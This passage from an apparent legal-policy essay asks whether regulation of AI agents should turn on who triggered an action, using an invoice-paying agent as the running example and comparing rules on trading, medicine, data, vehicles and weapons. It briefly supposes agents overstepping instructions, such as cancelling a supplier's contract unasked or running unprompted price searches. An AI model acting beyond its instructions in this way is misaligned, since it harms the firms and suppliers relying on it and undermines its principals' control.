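| Looks for bargains from the provider's cloud computer, although nobody asked it to | Unclear, with no specific direction from the user | The user's if the search serves a goal the user gave; the provider's if it gathers prices for the provider's own business |

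Wu's wording leaves some doubt about the last row. The presumption protects an agent that carries out a task its user assigned, and Wu describes the exception as use that goes beyond the user's "immediate command". An unprompted search doesn't follow an immediate command. But agency law also allows acts necessary or incidental to the user's objectives, and a search for lower prices could qualify if the user had asked the agent to save money. A broad standing goal would then give the agent broad permission, which websites would have good reason to resist.

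Laws that require intent are also harder to apply when an agent acts without a request. If a user tells an agent to enter a forbidden website, a prosecutor can use the instruction as evidence of intent, but if the agent enters on its own judgement, it may be that neither the user nor the provider intended the visit. Wu says the intent must belong to a human, and finds it in the user whose errand the agent was running, but a vague errand is weak evidence that the user wanted a particular website visited. The absence of a request could therefore leave a gap in criminal liability, even if the provider could still be liable for carelessness.

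A request doesn't always make the user the responsible party, either. internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* compares the Perplexity ruling with the US Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo*. Aereo's equipment automatically transmitted whichever television programme a customer chose, yet the Court held that Aereo was performing the copyrighted works. On the article's reading, this was because Aereo had built its whole system to produce those transmissions. A company that designed an agent to get around a particular website's blocks might likewise be responsible for the visits its users requested.

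### Uninstructed behaviour

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's published account of the character and conduct it wants from its models, holds uninstructed behaviour to a higher standard than instructed behaviour. It also treats direct harms as more serious than harms that occur through another person's free choice. Claude should therefore be more cautious about a harmful step it takes on its own judgement than about the same step when a user has asked for it.

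People judge one another in a similar way. An accountant who moves a client's money into a bad investment at the client's request may deserve some blame for not objecting, but one who moves it unasked deserves more. A request gives the accountant evidence of what the client wants and makes the client partly responsible for the decision.

The distinction between instructed and uninstructed behaviour differs from the one between prompted and unprompted runs. When an email starts the agent in E and the agent pays a £400 invoice, the payment is instructed in an ordinary sense, because the firm told it to pay such invoices. If an employee asks the agent in C to pay the month's invoices and it also cancels a supplier's contract, the cancellation is uninstructed, even though a person started the run.

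Holding Claude to a higher standard also doesn't reduce anyone else's responsibility. The constitution guides how Anthropic trains its models, and it can't relieve a firm of its legal duties. If the agent cancels the contract, Anthropic may have reason to improve the model, but the supplier can still hold the firm to the agreement.

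## Where existing law draws the line

Regulators of trading, medicine, personal data, cars and weapons have all had to decide how automated a system must be before different rules apply. None based the threshold on whether a person had asked for the action. Two of their texts use the word "initiate", but neither uses it to separate prompted runs from unprompted ones.

### Trading: any decision about an order

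In the EU, a firm that trades shares with software has extra duties if the trading counts as algorithmic. It must test its algorithms, block orders that exceed preset limits on price and size, and assess its own compliance every year. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, trading is algorithmic if a computer algorithm automatically determines parameters of an order, "such as whether to initiate the order, the timing, price or quantity", with limited or no human intervention (quoted in ESMA, 2022).

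Starting the order is one item on that list, and any one item is enough. Suppose a trader has a program split a purchase of 100,000 shares into small orders over the day. The trader started the purchase, but the trading is algorithmic because the program sets the size and timing of each order. A program that watches the market all night and alerts a trader to an opportunity doesn't count as algorithmic trading, provided that no algorithm then executes the order. An unprompted start is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make trading algorithmic. The UK has kept the EU definition, and the *algorithmic trading* entry in the FCA's rulebook also excludes systems that only route orders, confirm them or process completed trades.

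Some firms require a trader to authorise every order, but this doesn't take them outside the definition of algorithmic trading either. A firm could argue that such approval is more than "limited" human intervention. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) rejects that argument because an algorithm has still determined part of the order. The briefing isn't binding, and its reading seems at first to make the words about human intervention almost redundant, but a more detailed EU rule supports it. The UK version, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, treats human intervention as limited if the system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders "according to pre-determined parameters". The rule assumes that people have set limits in advance and still applies to the firm.

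High-frequency trading is a narrower category with stricter rules, and its definition does depend on whether a person is involved in each order. The FCA's definition of a *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* requires fast infrastructure, a high rate of messages, and a system that determines the initiation, generation, routing or execution of orders "without human intervention for individual trades or orders". EU rules set the threshold for a high message rate at an average of two messages a second for one financial instrument, or four a second across a whole trading venue. These are sharp cutoffs on a continuous scale, and markets do not change abruptly when a trader reaches them.

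If invoice payments were share orders, the agents in set-ups C, D and E would all be doing algorithmic trading. Under ESMA's reading, the approval step in D comes too late to change that.

### Medicine: starting a treatment

The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes the codes that US doctors use to bill for their work. Its *CPT Appendix S* sorts medical software into three categories so that the codes describe it consistently. Assistive software provides data for a doctor to interpret. Augmentative software produces a new measure, such as a risk score. Autonomous software reaches its own clinical interpretation without a doctor's involvement at the time. The appendix is not a law, but it can affect what doctors are paid for. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, payers use the appendix's terms to align their policies with what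 the software does, and the panel has accepted 43 codes classified this way.

Autonomous software has three levels, which the AMA revised in May 2026:

- **Level I** recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor decides whether to accept it.
- **Level II** also recommends treatment, but must give a doctor "a reasonable opportunity to negate the impending action" before it happens.
- **Level III** "automatically initiates management actions", which continue unless a doctor intervenes.

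In the earlier version of the AMA's *Appendix S Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, Level II software also "initiates" options, which a doctor can override. The revision uses "initiates" only for Level III. This makes the levels easier to tell apart, although Level II still resembles the veto period on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, in which the action goes ahead unless a person objects.

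"Initiates" here means "starts the treatment", regardless of who or what started the program. If a doctor sends a scan to a program that reads it and begins treatment automatically, the program is at Level III even though the doctor asked for the reading. If a heart monitor detects a problem and recommends a drug for a doctor to accept or reject, it is at Level I even though nobody asked for the recommendation. Set-ups C and E, in which the agent pays without approval, correspond to Level III, and D corresponds to Level I.

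### Personal data: a human who counts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. If a human takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the organisation has to meet only the GDPR's general duties.

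The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a company could try to avoid the rule by putting a person at the end of the process. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the borrower could have been left without protection, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and the agency claimed to have decided nothing.

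The UK has rewritten its own version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act also relaxes the restrictions, so organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about them and let them object, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

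Neither version depends on what triggers the decision. An automated loan decision normally follows the borrower's application, and that request doesn't weaken the borrower's protection. These rules would rarely cover the invoice agent, because they protect individuals rather than companies, and a £400 payment is unlikely to significantly affect even a sole trader.

### Cars: six levels and one legal line

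Engineers grade driving automation on six levels, from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 draws one legal line instead. A vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. If the government has authorised the vehicle as self-driving and the feature is switched on, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives, and the company behind the feature takes on that responsibility. Otherwise, the person is an ordinary driver, however much the car helps.

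The legal effect depends on whether the car was authorised, not on whether the driver was monitoring it. A driver doesn't gain immunity by falling asleep in an unauthorised car. Courts therefore don't have to work out whether the driver was paying attention before a crash, but somebody has to assess the technology in advance, which no authority does for invoice agents.

The line is less abrupt because the car can signal the user-in-charge to take over, and the immunity lasts through a transition period that gives them time to respond. For journeys with no user-in-charge, the Act provides for a licensed operator to oversee the vehicle. An empty car that sets off to collect a passenger therefore has a named organisation overseeing it, which some standing instructions lack.

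### Weapons: selecting the target

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval, and neither do certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

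The words "once activated" imply that a person starts the system. An autonomous weapon under the directive is therefore usually human-initiated by the definition used for AI agents, and the directive draws the line at the choice of target. The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and mines, which detonate without anyone's command at the time. So an agent that breaks into an enemy's computers could be highly autonomous and still not be covered.

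International talks have taken a similar approach. A group of government experts has been negotiating in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its draft text describes lethal autonomous weapons as weapons that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. The group's mandate ran to the end of 2026, the year by which the UN Secretary-General had called for a treaty. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

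### The five lines side by side

The last column of the table applies each line to set-ups C, D and E by analogy.

| Field | What crosses the line | Where the line falls | Which set-ups cross it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trading** | An algorithm determines any parameter of an order | At choosing, which includes choosing whether to start | C, D and E |
| **Medicine (Level III)** | Treatment begins and continues unless a doctor intervenes | At starting the treatment without human review | C and E |
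| **Personal data** | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | At the absence of human review | C and E, and D if the approver accepts everything |
| **Vehicles** | An authorised vehicle drives itself and nobody needs to monitor it | At the absence of human monitoring | E, and C if nobody needs to watch |
| **Weapons** | The system selects and engages targets after activation | At choosing | E, and arguably C |

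C is arguable in the last row because the employee asked for "the month's invoices", which resembles an operator selecting a specific group of targets. "Anything under £500" is looser and covers invoices that don't exist yet. This row comes closest of the five to separating C from E, but because the employee's choice in C is more specific, not because the employee started the run. No row puts C on one side and D and E on the other, as a rule based on the trigger would.

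MiFID II, which the EU adopted in 2014, explicitly names the decision to initiate an order and gives it the same weight as the decision about price. A defender of the threshold can object that lawmakers who wrote about drivers and weapon operators had no reason to treat self-starting machines differently, because they could assume that a person would set the machine going. That may explain the rules for driving and weapons, but it doesn't explain MiFID II, because firms had already been using algorithms to decide when to place orders for years before it was adopted.

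### How lawmakers are treating AI agents

The EU's AI Act defines AI systems to include machines designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". Osmond and Jego criticised the Act, among other texts, for treating autonomy as a quantity. But the Act attaches few consequences to a system's level of autonomy. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most of its substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, a category that depends on whether a system is part of certain regulated products or has a listed use in one of eight areas, such as education and the administration of justice.

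The Act therefore treats the invoice set-ups much alike. Paying suppliers isn't a listed use, so even the agent in F, which finds its own work, wouldn't normally face the high-risk duties. ESMA notes that AI-based algorithmic trading isn't currently listed as high-risk either, although the list is subject to annual review. By contrast, software that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk, even if a recruiter requests each ranking and reads the result.

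Autonomy matters more once a system is high-risk. Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. It also sets a fixed rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers evidently saw no contradiction in requiring proportionate oversight for most systems and a fixed rule where a mistake could lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

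These duties are not yet in force. In June 2026, the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the duties will suit agents, because the Act's oversight provisions fit poorly with systems that people intend to leave running on their own. They also argue that regulators who check only intermittently can't intervene when an agent goes wrong. In one of their examples, an experiment, Anthropic's Claude ran a small office shop for a month. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and offered to deliver products in person. No single sale was a serious failure, so inspecting any one of them could have missed the problem.

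Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes a scheme designed for agents, with five levels of autonomy. The levels are based on how broad the agent's functions are, which tools and environments it can reach, and who controls it. Control includes who decides when the agent acts as well as how, so the trigger counts only as one part of control.

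The levels are meant to help courts decide who should pay for harm. As in the UK's law on self-driving vehicles, liability would move from users towards developers as users lost control. In its summary, Interface has responsibility starting to shift at levels 3 and 4, but in the main text it leaves responsibility with users through level 3 and moves it away from them at levels 4 and 5. This inconsistency could be worth a lot of money to a developer of level 3 agents. Interface also warns against applying the principle mechanically, because users who were free of liability at level 5 might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly, and concludes that neither side should be "fully off the hook".

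Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It asks organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and help end users act responsibly. An agent's autonomy is one factor in its risk, along with its access to sensitive data, its ability to change other systems and whether its actions can be reversed. The framework recommends human approval at checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, for example payments, and regular checks that the oversight works. Under this advice, C needs a checkpoint as much as E does. But ignoring the advice breaks no law, so Singapore hasn't had to specify exactly when an action becomes high-stakes.

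### Dimmers and light switches

A binding rule has to be more exact. In *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014), the legal scholar Adam Kolber distinguishes two kinds of law. In a smooth law, a gradual change in the input, such as a driver's speed, gradually changes the output, such as the fine. In a bumpy law, a small change in the input sometimes has no effect and sometimes has a dramatic one. Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, compares a smooth law to a dimmer and a bumpy law to an ordinary light switch. In Arkansas, for instance, a bumpy law can add ten years to the sentence for selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school. A seller 1,001 feet away faces no increase, while sellers 100 and 900 feet away face the same one.

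Kolber accepts that bumpy laws have real advantages. Deciding whether someone has crossed a line usually takes less work than measuring how far along a scale they are. A fixed line can also give people clearer notice of the penalty, and it leaves officials less discretion, which may reduce bias. These advantages all apply to agents. An inspector can check a log for a person's message in a minute, whereas two inspectors could easily disagree about whether an agent's autonomy is 6 or 7 out of 10. A firm can also find out whether the rule will apply to an agent before buying it.

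The drawback is that the law has to treat cases that differ only slightly as if they were far apart, which Kolber calls "rounding error". *Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber, 2021) adds that putting the line in the right place matters more when the law is bumpy. Suppose lawmakers set a speed limit of 60 miles per hour when 65 would have been better. The table compares two of Kolber's examples, a flat fine of $100 and a fine of $10 for every mile per hour over the limit.

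| Speed | Flat fine at a limit of 60 | Flat fine at a limit of 65 | Sliding fine at a limit of 60 | Sliding fine at a limit of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **62** | $100 | $0 | $20 | $0 |
| **90** | $100 | $100 | $300 | $250 |

With the flat fine, the mistake costs the slower driver $100 and the faster one nothing. With the sliding fine, it costs the slower driver $20 and the faster one $50. A smooth law still leaves the error in place but spreads it over more people in smaller amounts.

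Lawmakers regulating AI-initiated payments would have to draw a line with very little information. Kolber compares this to dividing a hundred women into "tall" and "not tall" without knowing whether the purpose is to reach a shelf or to play professional basketball. Regulators don't have good figures on how often prompted and unprompted agents cause harm, so they can't yet tell how much a firm's duties should depend on whether the agent was prompted.

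A smooth law isn't always better. Kolber's example is the US rule that police may arrest someone in public without a warrant for a felony but generally not for a past misdemeanour. The two categories match the seriousness of crimes only roughly, but an officer in the street can apply them. Fox and Goldin compare the two designs for taxes in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* (2020), considering administration and opportunities for tax planning. They argue that sliding scales are often feasible and can often serve tax policy better.

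A bumpy law doesn't need a clear line, either. Kolber distinguishes the shape of a law from the wording of its threshold, which may be a precise rule ("above 60 miles per hour") or a general standard ("at an unsafe speed"). The UK's test of "meaningful human involvement" is a standard with an all-or-nothing result. Its results are harder to predict than those of a rule about triggers, and a small difference in the quality of a review can still decide whether a person has the extra protections.

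### Turning E into C

Suppose a country requires a yearly £5,000 audit of any agent that makes AI-initiated payments. Set-up E needs the audit because an email starts the agent, while C is exempt because an employee starts it. A firm with an agent like E's could make it look like C's in several ways.

| What the firm changes | What the log then shows | What the rule would need to catch it |
|---|---|---|
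| A clerk presses "run" each morning, and the agent pays whatever has arrived since the day before | A person started every run | A test of whether the clerk knew what was due |
| An employee asks the agent in January to "pay this year's invoices", and each email wakes the paused run | One long run that a person started | A limit on how long a request lasts |
| A script sends the request every morning from an employee's account | A daily message from a person | Proof that a live person sent it |
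| Each email produces a pop-up, and a clerk clicks "process" | A separate request for every invoice | A test of whether the clerk looked at the invoice |

The morning button is probably the easiest. If pressing it takes ten seconds on each of 250 working days, the clerk spends about 42 minutes a year on it. At £20 an hour, that costs the firm £14 and saves it £5,000. The agent, its instructions and its mistakes stay the same. The result could even be worse than before, because C has no £500 limit and, once the agent is exempt, the rule gives the firm no reason to keep one. A £4,000 payment could then go out unchecked.

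Lawmakers could close the gap by defining a request as an instruction that names a particular payment. But the rule would then also cover C, where the employee doesn't name one, and it would depend on who chose the payment instead of what triggered it. A time limit on requests would keep the focus on the trigger, but lawmakers would need to decide whether a request expires after an hour, a day or a month, and the morning button would satisfy most of those limits.

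A rule about missing approval has a similar weakness. Suppose the audit applies to agents that pay without approval, and the firm receives 30 invoices a day. A clerk who spends two seconds clicking "approve" on each invoice needs about four hours a year, which costs £83. Checking each invoice for three minutes takes 375 hours and costs £7,500. The cost of the audit falls between the two, so a firm that wanted only to save money would choose the two-second approval, which does the least good.

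Existing laws suggest three defences against token approvals. ESMA gives no credit for a sign-off, so traders can't avoid the rules by clicking to approve. This is simple to enforce, but it also removes a reason to introduce a careful sign-off. Interface, by contrast, hopes developers will add approval steps to their agents in return for less liability. The UK's vehicle law relies on authorisation in advance, which avoids arguments about whether a human was paying attention but needs an authority with enough staff to test each system. The third defence, in data protection law, is to check whether the human involvement is real.

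Real involvement is hard to define, but a regulator could sometimes detect its absence. The firm's 30 invoices a day make 7,500 a year. If the agent proposes the wrong account for one payment in 500, about 15 of its proposals that year are wrong. An approver who catches only a fifth of them should reject about three, and if the errors are independent, the chance of rejecting none is (1 − 0.2/500)^7,500, or about 5%. A year without rejections would therefore be good evidence that nobody was checking properly. The test requires a reliable estimate of the agent's error rate, and an approver who knew about the test could defeat it by rejecting a few correct payments.

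The £500 limit can be gamed too. A supplier can avoid a check on a £2,000 invoice by sending five invoices for £400. Traders have long been able to do something similar by splitting a large order into smaller "child" orders, and ESMA expects firms to apply their limits to the original order as well as to each piece. A payment rule could likewise apply its limit to the total paid to one supplier in a month. ESMA also wants firms to watch for small adjustments that add up to an untested material change in an algorithm. A firm might drift from A to F in this way.

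The more a rule costs to obey, the more gaming we should expect. A rule for AI-initiated payments might cost a firm only £10 if all it had to do was name an owner for the agent and confirm the name every year. Few firms would spend £14 of a clerk's time to avoid that. A bright line at the trigger is therefore more likely to survive if it imposes a light duty than if it determines whether a firm faces an expensive audit.
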